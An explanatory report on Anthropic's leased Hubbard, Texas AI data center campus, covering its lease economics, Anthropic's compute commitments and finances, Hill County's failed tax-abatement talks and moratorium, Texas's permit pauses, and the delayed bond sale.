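Anthropic's biggest gain may be a lower price. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, estimates that a building with power rents for about $2 million per megawatt a year. Recent deals that include Nvidia's newest chips cost about $16 million per megawatt a year. Hubbard's computers will likely use roughly 850 MW, which would cost $1.7 billion a year for the buildings alone or $13.6 billion with the chips included.

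Leasing the chips separately would add to the smaller figure. If they cost $30 billion and Anthropic paid for them over five years at 6%, it would owe about $7.1 billion a year, or $8.8 billion with the rent. The remaining $4.8 billion would have to cover electricity and staff, and the rest would be the saving. Some of that saving would come from using TPUs instead of Nvidia's chips, but Anthropic could also use TPUs through Google's cloud.

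Anthropic also wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it cloud services while developing competing AI products. Anthropic has warned that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from its orders (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The Hubbard campus would only partly reduce this dependence, since Anthropic would run the site without Google's cloud but still rely on Google's chips and guarantee.

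Leasing the building first gives Anthropic time to choose its hardware. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic usually arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it is needed. For a building due in October 2027, Anthropic would decide between April and October 2026. It may not yet have chosen chips for the later buildings.

In exchange, Anthropic takes on payments it can't easily reduce. The charges in its 20-year power and data center contracts rise every year. If the rent at Hubbard started at $1.7 billion and rose 2% a year, it would reach about $2.5 billion in the twentieth year. Over that time, Anthropic would need about four generations of chips to keep the buildings useful.

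The prospectus also describes planned sites with their own gas-fired power, where Anthropic pays for the fuel with no upper limit. Hubbard closely matches that description, so its power contracts probably work the same way. Anthropic has itself acted as guarantor, promising up to $500 million to support an American data center landlord's power contract.

A late opening would hurt Anthropic too, even if it owed no rent. It would have to do without the capacity or buy more short-term capacity, which is expensive.

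### From Fluidstack to direct leases

Anthropic began moving away from the big cloud companies in November 2025, when it announced a $50 billion investment in data centers with Fluidstack (Anthropic, 2025). The first sites, in Texas and New York, were to open through 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) describes it as Anthropic's first major data center project outside its cloud partners.

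Anthropic's annualized revenue was under $9 billion at the time, and outside lenders supplied most of the money. Epoch AI traced about $15.2 billion of debt for five sites and another $34.5 billion for TPUs, which together almost exactly match the announced sum.

Those five sites will have a combined computing load of 1.43 GW. The largest, Meridian Arc, accounts for 430 MW, so Hubbard's first phase could be about twice its size. Rent at these sites starts as buildings are delivered. At TeraWulf's New York site, Fluidstack can extend its ten-year lease twice, by five years each time.

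In June 2026, The Information reported on more than a dozen preliminary leases, totaling over 1 GW, for data centers that Anthropic planned to operate itself. Google told reporters it doesn't comment on rumors or speculation, according to Austin Globe.

Hubbard may have been among those agreements. But its four leases, for about 850 MW of computers, would leave little capacity for the other eight or more agreements unless the total was well above 1 GW or The Information was counting only part of the campus.

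By leasing directly, Anthropic avoids paying Fluidstack a profit as the middleman. Anthropic's own credit also matters more to the landlord's lenders, which helps explain why it sought Google's support.

Two other leasing deals followed that summer. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists a 20-year lease of about 401 MW at a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky, which TeraWulf disclosed in a July filing. TeraWulf is to deliver the space in 2027 and 2028.

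In August, Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a company that will develop data centers and lease them to Anthropic. Funds run by Macquarie Asset Management will own it together with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) reports that these owners will also supply most of the equity for each project. The partners gave no budget, capacity, sites or dates. With such wealthy owners, Theseus might need less outside help to borrow than Nexus did.

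### Anthropic's other commitments

By November 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, under contracts that run until 2045. The figure comes from an amended prospectus, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Press accounts of the prospectus don't give a separate figure for Hubbard.

About $276 billion of the total is the minimum Anthropic must spend with three cloud companies. Anthropic owes this money even if it doesn't use the capacity, but payments begin only as the companies deliver it, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

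The capacity behind these contracts is less certain. InterCapital, an investment firm, lists up to 5 GW from Amazon and about 3.5 GW of TPUs from Google and Broadcom. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives 5 GW for the TPUs. The two TPU figures could refer to separate agreements or to the same one.

SpaceX sells Anthropic time on Nvidia chips. Under the initial contract, which Cape Fear Advisors found in SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. Forlini reports that further deals through October raised the possible total to $120.5 billion. Anthropic also uses AMD's chips through cloud providers.

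The Nscale deal is most like Hubbard because it too depends on a young company building a campus with its own power supply. Nscale, a British AI cloud company, agreed in August to provide about 460 MW of computing capacity in West Virginia for $44.6 billion, according to *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026). Unlike Nexus, Nscale supplies the chips as well as the building.

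Nscale disclosed in its prospectus that it had not secured the money to build or equip the site, and that Anthropic can leave if the financing isn't secured by a deadline. *Huang told Nscale to 'try less sleep'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee in late October but hadn't signed one. Under the terms being discussed, if Nscale missed its construction payments, Nvidia would temporarily take over the site and help find a buyer and a new tenant. The guarantee would protect lenders during construction, a period that Google's guarantee at Hubbard reportedly does not cover.

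Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* adds that Microsoft had dropped an earlier letter of intent for the same site. Anthropic and Nscale are also discussing a second building at about the same price.

Lenders were cautious about Anthropic's newer partners by the fall, as the Norwegian project shows. Volta, a startup only months old, was seeking about $5 billion of debt in October. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, report that wary lenders were getting high interest rates and a provision linked to credit ratings. Forkast describes a $1.3 billion standby letter of credit from J.P. Morgan. This is a bank's promise to pay if its customer doesn't, and it serves a similar purpose to Google's guarantee.

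The table is current as of early December 2026. It gives dollar amounts instead of capacity where the capacity is unclear, and a dash means a detail is unclear or unpublished.

| Supplier or project | Size | Start | Chip | Who finances it | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google cloud | At least $121.3 billion | — | TPU | Google | Signed | Sean |
| Google and Broadcom | 3.5 or 5 GW | 2027 | TPU | Partly outside lenders, with Broadcom's guarantee | Signed | InterCapital; Futurum Group |
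| Amazon | Up to 5 GW; at least $110.0 billion | — | Trainium, Amazon's own chip | Amazon | Signed | InterCapital; Sean |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | — | — | Microsoft | Signed | Sean |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2026 | Nvidia | SpaceX | Signed | Forlini |
| Fluidstack, five sites | 1.43 GW computing load | From 2026 | TPU | Project lenders, with Google's backing | Signed | Epoch AI |
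| Hubbard | About 850 MW computing load (estimate) | Late 2027 | TPU | Banks and Eagle Point's group | Leases reported by unnamed sources | Wall Street Journal |
| TeraWulf, Kentucky | About 401 MW | 2027 | — | — | Signed | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Nscale, West Virginia | About 460 MW computing load | — | Nvidia | Not yet secured; Nvidia guarantee under discussion | Signed, but Anthropic may leave | Deutscher; Dina |
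| Theseus | — | — | — | Macquarie funds and GIC | Partnership announced | Macquarie |
| Volta, Norway | — | — | — | About $5 billion of debt, sought in October | Debt sale reported | DiMauro and Hoffman |

### How much of the total is Hubbard?

Adding up the table would count some computers twice, because a TPU from Broadcom also needs a building from a company such as Fluidstack or Nexus. Lockwood, who keeps an online list of large AI sites, notes a similar problem with the Fluidstack plan, because its unnamed locations could be the TeraWulf and Cipher sites or new ones.

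The commitments with a published capacity total about 9 GW if all the TPU sites draw on a single 3.5 GW supply, and closer to 16 GW if both TPU figures are separate deals and nothing overlaps.

| Measure at Hubbard | Amount | Share of 9 to 16 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 1.6 GW | 10% to 18% |
| Site load | About 1 GW | 6% to 11% |
| Computing load | About 850 MW | 5% to 9% |

Computing load is the fairest basis for comparison because the Fluidstack and Nscale figures also measure it, though the Amazon and Google figures may measure something else. The true share is lower than the share in the table because the total leaves out SpaceX and Microsoft.

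The 850 MW is an estimate, but it can be checked against the cost of Nscale's campus. According to Channel Insider, all three buildings there would provide 1.35 GW and cost $71 billion, including $47 billion for processors. The other $24 billion, which covers the power supply as well, is about $18 million per megawatt. At that price, Hubbard's $16 billion would pay for about 900 MW.

Hubbard makes up a larger share of Anthropic's TPU plans than of its spending commitments. If the campus's chips come from the Google and Broadcom supply, it would hold about a fifth of that supply. At $1.7 billion a year, 15 to 20 years of rent would total $26 billion to $34 billion, or 3% to 4% of everything Anthropic has promised to spend.

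### What would the TPUs do?

Anthropic hasn't announced whether it will use the Hubbard campus to train new models, serve customers, or both. Training models and serving customers have different site requirements.

In training, thousands of chips work on one model for weeks or months and constantly exchange results. It helps to have them close together on fast connections, which Google builds into its TPU systems. A campus with hundreds of megawatts in a few neighboring buildings suits this well. If the power fails, engineers can restart from the last saved copy of the model and lose only the work done since.

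Serving is easier to spread across sites because each request needs only a small group of chips and can go wherever there is room. But customers notice outages immediately, so an off-grid campus would need enough spare capacity elsewhere to handle its traffic during an outage. Central Texas is close enough to users across the United States that distance would add only a fraction of a second to each reply.

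Anthropic can probably switch Hubbard between the two. Forlini describes software that Anthropic spent years building to assign work across Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD chips. But engineers have to adapt programs to each kind of chip, so a campus full of TPUs is most valuable to a company that already uses them heavily. 22V Research expects chips from Broadcom, which include TPUs, to make up more than 70% of Anthropic's computing by the end of the decade.

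### Can Anthropic afford the rent?

Anthropic's current revenue could easily cover Hubbard by itself. It took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. The estimated annual rent of $1.7 billion would be 2.5% of that, and rent and chips together about 13%. Neither is due yet, since the first building won't open before late 2027.

The campus also has to bring in enough revenue to justify its cost. In the second quarter, Anthropic made a little over two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. To match that ratio, a full campus costing $8.8 billion a year for rent and chips would need to support about $18 billion of annual revenue, more than a quarter of Anthropic's current revenue.

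It is unclear whether Anthropic can afford Hubbard along with its other commitments. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion of its commitments are due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than its annualized revenue. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion in total before the end of 2030, which averages about $117 billion a year after the first year. To keep computing costs at 55% of revenue, as in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would need about $213 billion in annual revenue, three times its current rate.

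Anthropic's revenue has recently grown fast enough to triple in less than a year, though growth is slowing. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, after rising 144% in the one before. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The two causes were the cost of short-term computing and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, Anthropic had a profit margin of 15%. This suggests that its basic business can support rent, and cheaper long-term capacity should help.

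Anthropic's cash gives it time. Nolan puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion on 30 September. In November it went public at $83 a share, raising more than $81.3 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Nearly all of that money probably went to the company, because Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before, lists existing shareholders as selling only about 3% of the shares on offer.

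The two sums total about $228 billion, three times the commitments due in the first year. Anthropic was therefore a much stronger tenant by December than when Nexus's banks first agreed to rely on Google.

But cash on hand can't guarantee 15 or 20 years of rent. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its computing bills are fixed. If a competitor offered a better or much cheaper model, Anthropic's revenue could fall long before the leases ended.

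About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, roughly a quarter of the total, is either cancellable or conditional, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). In a slump, Anthropic would probably drop contracts like its original SpaceX deal, with its 90-day exit, before it defaulted on a long lease. That would help Hubbard's lenders, provided Anthropic has no similar exit from its leases there.

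## What did Hill County do about the project?

Hill County had little power to stop the Hubbard campus and never directly tried to. Its leaders spent the winter negotiating a tax break that Nexus then gave up. In May 2026 they banned new data centers for a year, but the ban exempted projects already under construction. They repealed it after 23 days because another developer had sued.

The county's governing body is called the commissioners court, although it isn't a court of law. It consists of four elected commissioners and the county judge, Shane Brassell, who presides and can vote.

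### The town hall and the tax request

Nexus started preparing the site in November 2025 and held a town hall in Hubbard the same month. City of Hubbard's *November 18 2025 Regular Session* (2025) records that the company was running the event itself without a live stream and had a question-and-answer page on its website. Nexus later said 250 people had attended. At a county hearing in February, a resident, Amy Teal, asked why nobody had been allowed to record the town hall. According to Lakelander, a Nexus representative replied that he didn't know who had asked for that rule and that the company was scheduling regular town halls.

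The county seems to have learned the size of the project late. According to KXXV's *Nexus Data Center withdraws tax break agreement*, Brassell said Nexus first told the county it had bought 400 acres and later put the figure at about 3,000. Eagle Point gave a similar figure, 2,900 acres, in March.

At the town hall, Megan Claydon, a senior vice president at Nexus, said the company would invest billions of dollars in the county and wanted a tax agreement with the county alone. "That is not a free ride we are looking for," she said. Nexus wanted a payment in lieu of taxes, or PILOT, in which a company pays agreed amounts instead of ordinary taxes. Claydon said the PILOT would make the company's costs and the county's income predictable for ten years.

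### How a reinvestment zone and an abatement work

Hill County's commissioners approved a reinvestment zone for Nexus on 10 February 2026. A Texas county must create such a zone before it can consider a tax abatement there, but creating one doesn't change anyone's tax bill.

The abatement is a contract in which the county agrees, for up to ten years, not to tax some or all of the value that a project adds to the land. The county can ask for commitments in return. The owner still pays tax on what the land was worth before the project.

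Hill County had used this process for energy projects. The Lakelander's *Court proposes abatement for battery storage project* (2024) describes a 10-acre zone for a $115 million battery site. In January 2026, the county amended a 2023 abatement agreement for a solar and battery project worth about $320 million, according to The Lakelander's *Court approves changes to tax abatement agreement* (2026). The Hubbard campus would be far larger than either project.

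Neither side has published the terms they discussed, so these figures only illustrate how much tax could be involved. At a county rate of 40 cents per $100 of value, taxing the four buildings at their declared cost of $1.6 billion would raise $6.4 million a year. If the campus were valued at $16 billion for tax purposes, it would raise $64 million a year. The equipment would lose value as it aged, though Anthropic's chips could add to the taxable total.

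Texas school districts can't grant these abatements, so the local district would tax the campus in full either way. The district might not keep most of the money, because the state's school funding formula offsets much of the gain from new property, largely by reducing state aid.

### Why did Nexus withdraw?

Residents pressed the commissioners to refuse. At a meeting on 24 February, Teal argued that Nexus would build with or without an abatement, so the county had no reason to give one. Linda Polley, whose family has owned land in the county for generations, said the negotiations lacked transparency. Jeff Mashburn, who has worked on energy projects and data centers, complained that companies receive tens of millions of dollars in incentives while school districts ask voters to approve new debt. The Lakelander's *Citizens voice concerns about Nexus data center negotiations* (2026) reports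 that the commissioners then continued their discussions in private.

On 7 April Brassell announced that Nexus had withdrawn its request without giving the county a reason. "It could be due to our negotiation tactics, I'm not exactly sure," Brassell said, according to The Lakelander's *Nexus pulls out of county tax abatement negotiations* (2026).

The withdrawal came 11 days after the Financial Times reported that Google was close to backing the campus. With that support likely, Nexus may have decided that the tax saving wasn't worth the county's conditions or more public hearings. Nexus may also have had little to gain, because data center leases often make the tenant pay the property tax. If Anthropic's lease does, an abatement would mainly have helped Anthropic.

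As Teal predicted, Nexus went on building without the tax break. The county can now tax the campus in full, but it lost its best chance to set conditions. Commissioner Jim Holcomb told KXXV he had mixed emotions because the effect on tax rates was complex and much about it was unknown. He also said the county had hoped a deal would "mitigate the impact on the surrounding communities".

Officials in nearby Freestone County faced the same problem in June, when the developer CyrusOne dropped its own request for an abatement. Freestone County Times (2026) quoted County Judge Lloyd Lane telling residents that as long as the company obeyed environmental laws, "we can't hold them to anything."

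### Residents' objections and Nexus's answers

Most of the objections came up at county meetings. Nexus answered some there and others at the town hall or before Hubbard's city council. Jerry Schafer of Nexus gave the answers below on trucks and local air quality, according to City of Hubbard's *February 17 2026 Regular Session* (2026).

| Concern | Nexus's answer | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
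| Water use during drought | Rainwater, treated effluent and a backup well | How much the campus will need |
| Noise, including for people two miles away | No more than 65 decibels | Where Nexus will measure it |
| Air pollution, asthma and heart disease | Preliminary tests indicate no local harm; regulators will watch emissions closely | What the tests covered |
| Truck traffic on Highway 171 | Rock trucks use Road 3369 instead | Who pays for wear on that road |
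| Faults spreading to the public grid | The plant will have no grid connection | Little, if the campus stays off-grid |
| Loss of farmland and rural life | No specific answer reported | Whether later phases will take more land |

Schafer also told the council that Nexus had submitted an air permit application, presumably the one for the turbines.

Nexus promised around 2,500 construction jobs over several years. It said permanent jobs would follow, some for specialists who would move to Hubbard and others for local workers, but reports of the hearing don't give a number. According to a report quoted by The Texas Tribune, a finished data center employs about 100 people. Texas's sales tax exemption requires a data center of at least 100,000 square feet to create only 20 jobs.

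Nexus's largest offer to the community was a $50 million program for local infrastructure and economic development. The company described the program as a partnership with Hubbard and Hill County, but Brassell told KXXV that wasn't true. It is unclear how Nexus would spend the money, or whether the offer depended on a tax deal. At the illustrative tax rate, ten years of county tax on the campus would total between $64 million and $640 million before depreciation, so $50 million would not make up for a full abatement.

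### The moratorium

In February, Brassell said Nexus was the only active data center project he knew of in the county. By mid-May there were eight potential developments, according to *Texas county passes 1-year data center construction ban* (Lee, 2026). The most recent to alarm residents was a 300-acre proposal from Provident Data Centers of Dallas near Hillsboro, the county seat (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

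On 12 May, after nearly four hours of public comment, the commissioners court voted 3–2 for a moratorium of up to 12 months. The moratorium, apparently the first by a Texas county, covered new data centers of more than 1,000 square feet, large batteries and power plants on land outside city limits. Holcomb, who proposed it, said developers were "coming faster than we can keep up with them". Brassell, who cast the deciding vote, said that he had struggled to balance the county's future against private property rights, but that he did not want data centers in Hill County.

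Two commissioners voted against the moratorium. One of them, Scotty Hawkins, said he also wanted to stop data centers but thought the moratorium was illegal.

The moratorium didn't stop work at Hubbard. The Lakelander's *Hill County passes first data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the moratorium exempted existing projects, including data centers already under construction, and names Nexus's as one of those under construction. Nexus later gave the state a January start date for its first building.

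A longer moratorium might have led to a dispute over whether it covered the rest of the campus. The second building's registered start date was 30 June, and the county could have claimed that the building or the turbines counted as new construction. Nexus could have replied that they were part of one existing project. After the moratorium was repealed on 4 June, nobody had to settle the question.

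### Why couldn't the county just say no?

Texas counties generally can't use zoning to decide what people build and where, as cities can. They have only the powers that the state constitution or a statute gives them, plus any that are indispensable to using those powers. If there is reasonable doubt about whether a county has a power, the courts rule that it doesn't. Robert Paterson, a land use professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the state treats counties as "rural toddlers that can't be trusted with full powers".

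This makes unincorporated land attractive to developers. The Tribune found that nearly half of the data centers planned in Texas would be outside city limits, compared with 12% of existing ones. Hill County can regulate roads, drainage, building in floodplains and the division of land into lots. It doesn't require a building permit, as Brassell had confirmed in a letter to a developer.

Before the vote, County Attorney David Holmes warned that the moratorium was beyond the county's powers and would quickly lead to litigation. He cited a state attorney general's opinion about solar farms, which he called "very analogous". He said even Texas cities could impose no more than two three-month moratoriums.

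### The lawsuit

On 27 May, RCM Hill, the developer that had received Brassell's letter, sued the county and the three members who had voted yes. RCM Hill wanted to build a 1,235 MW data center called Project Aquila on more than 800 acres near Hillsboro. It has no reported connection to Nexus.

RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) argues first that the county had no legal power to impose the moratorium. It also claims that the county took the company's property without compensation, denied it due process and interfered with its contracts. The company had agreed to pay about $100,000 an acre for farmland appraised at roughly $7,100, a price that made sense only if it could build a data center.

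Unlike Nexus, RCM Hill planned to use the public grid, and the grid operator required it to show by July that it had every local approval it needed. It couldn't do that during the moratorium. The company said missing the deadline would delay its power supply and could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

The argument about the county's powers was the strongest. The county's own lawyer agreed with it, and the complaint quotes Brassell as saying "it's illegal" before voting for the moratorium. In *Machines Fight Back* (2026), the law firm K&L Gates expected this to be developers' main argument against Texas counties.

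The claim for more than $100 million in damages looks weaker. RCM Hill had spent nearly $1 million and didn't yet own the land. The US Supreme Court also ruled in a 2002 case about Lake Tahoe that a temporary building moratorium is not automatically a taking of property. But a county this small could hardly risk losing even part of the $100 million.

Adrian Shelley, Texas director of Public Citizen, called the suit a "bullying tactic" in the group's *Data Center Developer Uses Courts to Bully Hill County* and blamed state leaders for leaving communities to fend for themselves.

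### The checklist that replaced it

On 4 June the commissioners court voted unanimously to repeal the moratorium. Commissioner Larry Crumpton, who had supported the moratorium, said "We tried" and cited the county's liability. The court then approved a checklist for large developments that residents campaigning against the projects had first proposed.

Under the new policy, a developer must submit a full set of plans before asking the county for an approval, a road agreement or a tax abatement. The plans must cover water, drainage, emissions, noise and emergency planning, among other things. The developer must also put money in escrow so the county can hire its own engineers to review the plans. The Lakelander's *County rescinds data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the court wanted developers to notify neighbors with signs and newspaper notices.

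The checklist may do little at Hubbard because it takes effect when a developer wants something from the county, and Nexus had already given up its tax request and started building. It could matter for a later phase if, for example, Nexus needs a new road agreement. In June a solar company gave the county $50,000 for road improvements under such an agreement, according to The Lakelander's *Federal suit moves forward despite county reversal* (2026).

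The county's authority for the checklist is also uncertain. Brassell told Goldenstein (2026), in *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*, that the checklist rested on several state laws and had a stronger legal basis than the moratorium. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) says questions remain about whether the county can impose it, but notes that reviews like this can slow a project or raise its cost without banning it.

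The commissioners considered adopting national fire safety standards until Greg Brown, who heads one of the county's emergency services districts, warned that volunteer fire departments couldn't afford to meet them. He expected about five departments to close within six months. The county began looking at other model codes it could adapt, and at hiring a fire marshal.

RCM Hill withdrew its suit later in the summer, some time after the repeal, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward the developer's legal fees. In KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*, Brassell said the outcome felt like a loss in many ways, but that the fight had uncovered projects the county hadn't known about and drawn national attention. He had told Goldenstein earlier that some of the less desirable developers left the county during the moratorium.

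In November, KXXV's *New data center project being explored near Hillsboro* (2026) reported that another company was looking at a property outside Hillsboro's city limits for a data center separate from Provident's.

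## Why was the bond sale postponed?

The banks that lent to the Hubbard campus planned to sell $5 billion to $7 billion of bonds in September 2026 and use the money to repay part of their bridge loan. On 28 October Bloomberg reported that the sale had been shelved and might be spread over the next year. It attributed the delay to Texas's pause on data center approvals. No company has publicly confirmed the planned sale or the delay.

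On 21 September, the governor paused a type of permit that Hubbard still needs, which could plausibly have triggered the postponement. But lenders were also becoming wary of AI debt outside Texas, which better explains why the banks might now take a year to sell the bonds.

### Why don't the banks keep the loan?

A bank that makes a bridge loan earns a fee for arranging it and expects to be repaid fairly soon. If the bank kept the loan, it would have too much money lent to one borrower. US national banks generally can't lend more than 15% of their capital to a single borrower, and most set lower limits. Banks also watch how many of their loans depend on the same tenant. Morgan Stanley, for example, is helping to finance Anthropic's chips as well as this campus.

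A loan also uses up capital, because regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money so that losses don't fall on depositors. If that share were 10%, a fully drawn $14 billion loan would tie up $1.4 billion for as long as the banks held it. Selling the debt frees that capital for new loans, which earn the banks new fees.

By August the banks already had too much data center debt. 董, summarizing the Financial Times, reports that several large banks had spent months seeking buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on data centers leased to Oracle. Some had turned to risk transfers, in which outside investors agree to absorb part of a bank's losses for a fee. The bankers who normally finance pipelines and airports had more AI projects than they could handle.

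Companies can raise much more money in the bond market than from banks because insurers, pension funds and many other investors buy bonds. At the time, large AI projects could also borrow more cheaply and quickly there.

### The August plan

The Financial Times reported on 5 August that the banks would refinance the $15 billion as soon as Nexus had drawn it. They expected to sell several separate bonds and perhaps to move part of the debt into the leveraged loan market, where investors buy loans made to companies with weak credit. The bonds would probably get a junk rating, because Google's guarantee starts only when the campus is complete.

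Nexus first needed a credit rating, according to *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026). A rating agency would have to study the leases, the power contracts, the construction plan and Google's guarantee, which usually takes weeks. September was therefore an ambitious date even before the state created another obstacle.

The sale would also have been very large for a first-time borrower. The junk bond for the Google-backed site in Abernathy raised $1.28 billion, so Nexus's bond would have been about four to five and a half times as big. It would still have repaid only a third to a half of the $15 billion.

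The banks had hoped to complete a big bond sale in September, but they always expected more than one sale. Spreading the sales over a year is a smaller change than the word "shelved" suggests.

### What did the state do?

Governor Greg Abbott had been one of the industry's main supporters. In 2015, he signed a 20-year sales tax exemption for large data centers (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). In November 2025, he joined Google executives to announce a $40 billion investment and called Texas the "epicenter of AI development".

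Abbott changed his position in the summer of 2026, as rural opposition grew and his November reelection vote approached. In June he told regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the grid equipment built for them. At a campaign stop on 30 June he called for a ban on AI data centers in rural neighborhoods and an end to the tax break.

The first pause came on 3 August, when Abbott ordered the Public Utility Commission, which regulates electricity, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the main grid, to audit every data center seeking a grid connection. None could move forward until the audit was complete. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) reported that ERCOT had more than 474 GW of connection requests, over five times the state's record peak demand, with data centers accounting for about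 90%. Developers had to disclose their tax breaks, water use, cooling systems, on-site generation and owners.

The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). About 300 large data centers could face delays, but the directive left out many other projects, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

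On 21 September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. He wrote that "TCEQ will issue no permits sought by data center projects" until ERCOT and the Texas Water Development Board, the state's water planner, had completed their audits. Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, reports that Abbott wanted TCEQ to consider the audits when ruling on future applications.

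On 19 October, TCEQ's interim executive director told Abbott that the agency had paused permits for construction or infrastructure "directly supporting data centers", but the same day Public Citizen listed more than a dozen data center plans that were still advancing. At least six had received stormwater permits since the order, according to *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026). Developers need these permits before they can clear and level a large site. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) gives a higher count of 35 "permitting actions", which may include intermediate steps as well as final approvals.

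TCEQ said on 20 October that it had suspended the stormwater permits. Tom's Hardware's *Texas has suspended 17 data center construction permits* blames an automated portal that kept running for a month after the order. *TCEQ shuts down permit filing system amid data center dispute* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that the agency then disabled its online filing system. TCEQ required paper applications instead, which its staff would review.

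The lapse therefore looks more like the result of an unattended computer system than of a decision to ignore the governor. We can infer little from it about Hubbard's turbines, because TCEQ's staff themselves review air permits for large power plants.

Abbott lost the election on 3 November to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had predicted he would lift the pause right after the vote. On 13 November his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect nearby communities. By 16 November TCEQ was issuing permits again.

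That did not meet the condition Abbott had set in September, that both audits be complete. ERCOT had received answers from 93% of 465 projects but had not yet published its findings, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), and the notice apparently didn't cover the water board's audit. Public Citizen complained in *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) that TCEQ had restarted without telling the public, and called on the agency's commissioners to resign.

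### Did the pauses apply to Hubbard?

The August pause covered projects seeking a connection to ERCOT's grid. Nexus has told regulators that its Hubbard plant won't connect to the grid, so the pause didn't directly apply to the campus. It may even have made the campus more valuable by delaying competing sites that depend on the grid.

The September order made no exception for campuses with their own power, which still need air permits from TCEQ. The table shows how the two pauses would have affected each approval at Hubbard.

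| Approval | Position when the state acted | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Nexus doesn't plan to have one | None |
| Air permit for the 24 engines | Granted in June 2025 | None, because the order stopped new permits |
| Air permit for up to 5.2 GW of turbines | Pending | No approval possible from 21 September until mid-November |
| Permit for backup diesel generators | Nexus had applied to install them | Frozen if still pending |
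| Stormwater permits | Work on the first two buildings was already due to have started | Little for those buildings, but a possible delay for new land |

It isn't clear whether the order delayed Nexus. TCEQ's permit freeze lasted eight weeks, and the agency might not have ruled on the turbines in that period anyway. It is also unclear whether any of the suspended stormwater permits were for Hubbard.

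Even without a delay, the order would have made the bonds harder to sell. Issuers have to disclose the main risks to bond buyers, so in late September Nexus would have had to tell them that the state had stopped issuing the permit for more than two thirds of its planned 1.6 GW plant, with no end date. Buyers would also have been lending during construction, before Google's guarantee begins. Waiting a few weeks for the state to clarify its position would have been sensible.

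The dates don't fully fit this explanation. Bond sales in the United States usually pick up after Labor Day, which fell on 7 September, and marketing even a large junk bond rarely takes more than two weeks. If the banks had been ready by then, they could have finished before Abbott's order on 21 September. Either they had planned the sale for the end of the month, or it was already running late, perhaps because Nexus still lacked a rating.

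The August pause could also have affected the sale indirectly, by showing that Abbott was willing to stop projects that had already spent large sums. Investors might have guessed that he would go further. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke advised lenders to check what their contracts allowed if a change in the law or an event outside anyone's control delayed a grid connection. A careful buyer of Hubbard's bonds would have made the same check for delays to the air permit.

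### Was the market for AI debt getting weaker?

Some lenders were uneasy before the state acted. The banks' trouble selling the Oracle-related loans began well before August. On 28 July, six days before the first pause, the website that published 董's article ran a headline about a jump in the interest rate on $12.5 billion of new Meta debt. Colliander described Wall Street's lenders in early August as increasingly unwilling to keep AI infrastructure debt on their own books.

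The clearest evidence from the fall is DiMauro and Hoffman's finding that lenders to Volta's project in Norway were wary. Texas politics can't have caused that wariness. Some of it was probably about Volta itself, which is a new company. But Nexus is also a young developer without a finished campus, and it was asking investors for at least as much.

Companies were also having trouble selling shares. AirTrunk, Firmus and SB Energy, which build data centers or their power supply, paused or withdrew planned stock market listings within about a week, according to the investment blog post *Data-center listings pulled and bonds dumped as AI stocks sell off* (Mark, 2026). AirTrunk and Firmus both began in Australia, so the problem extended beyond Texas.

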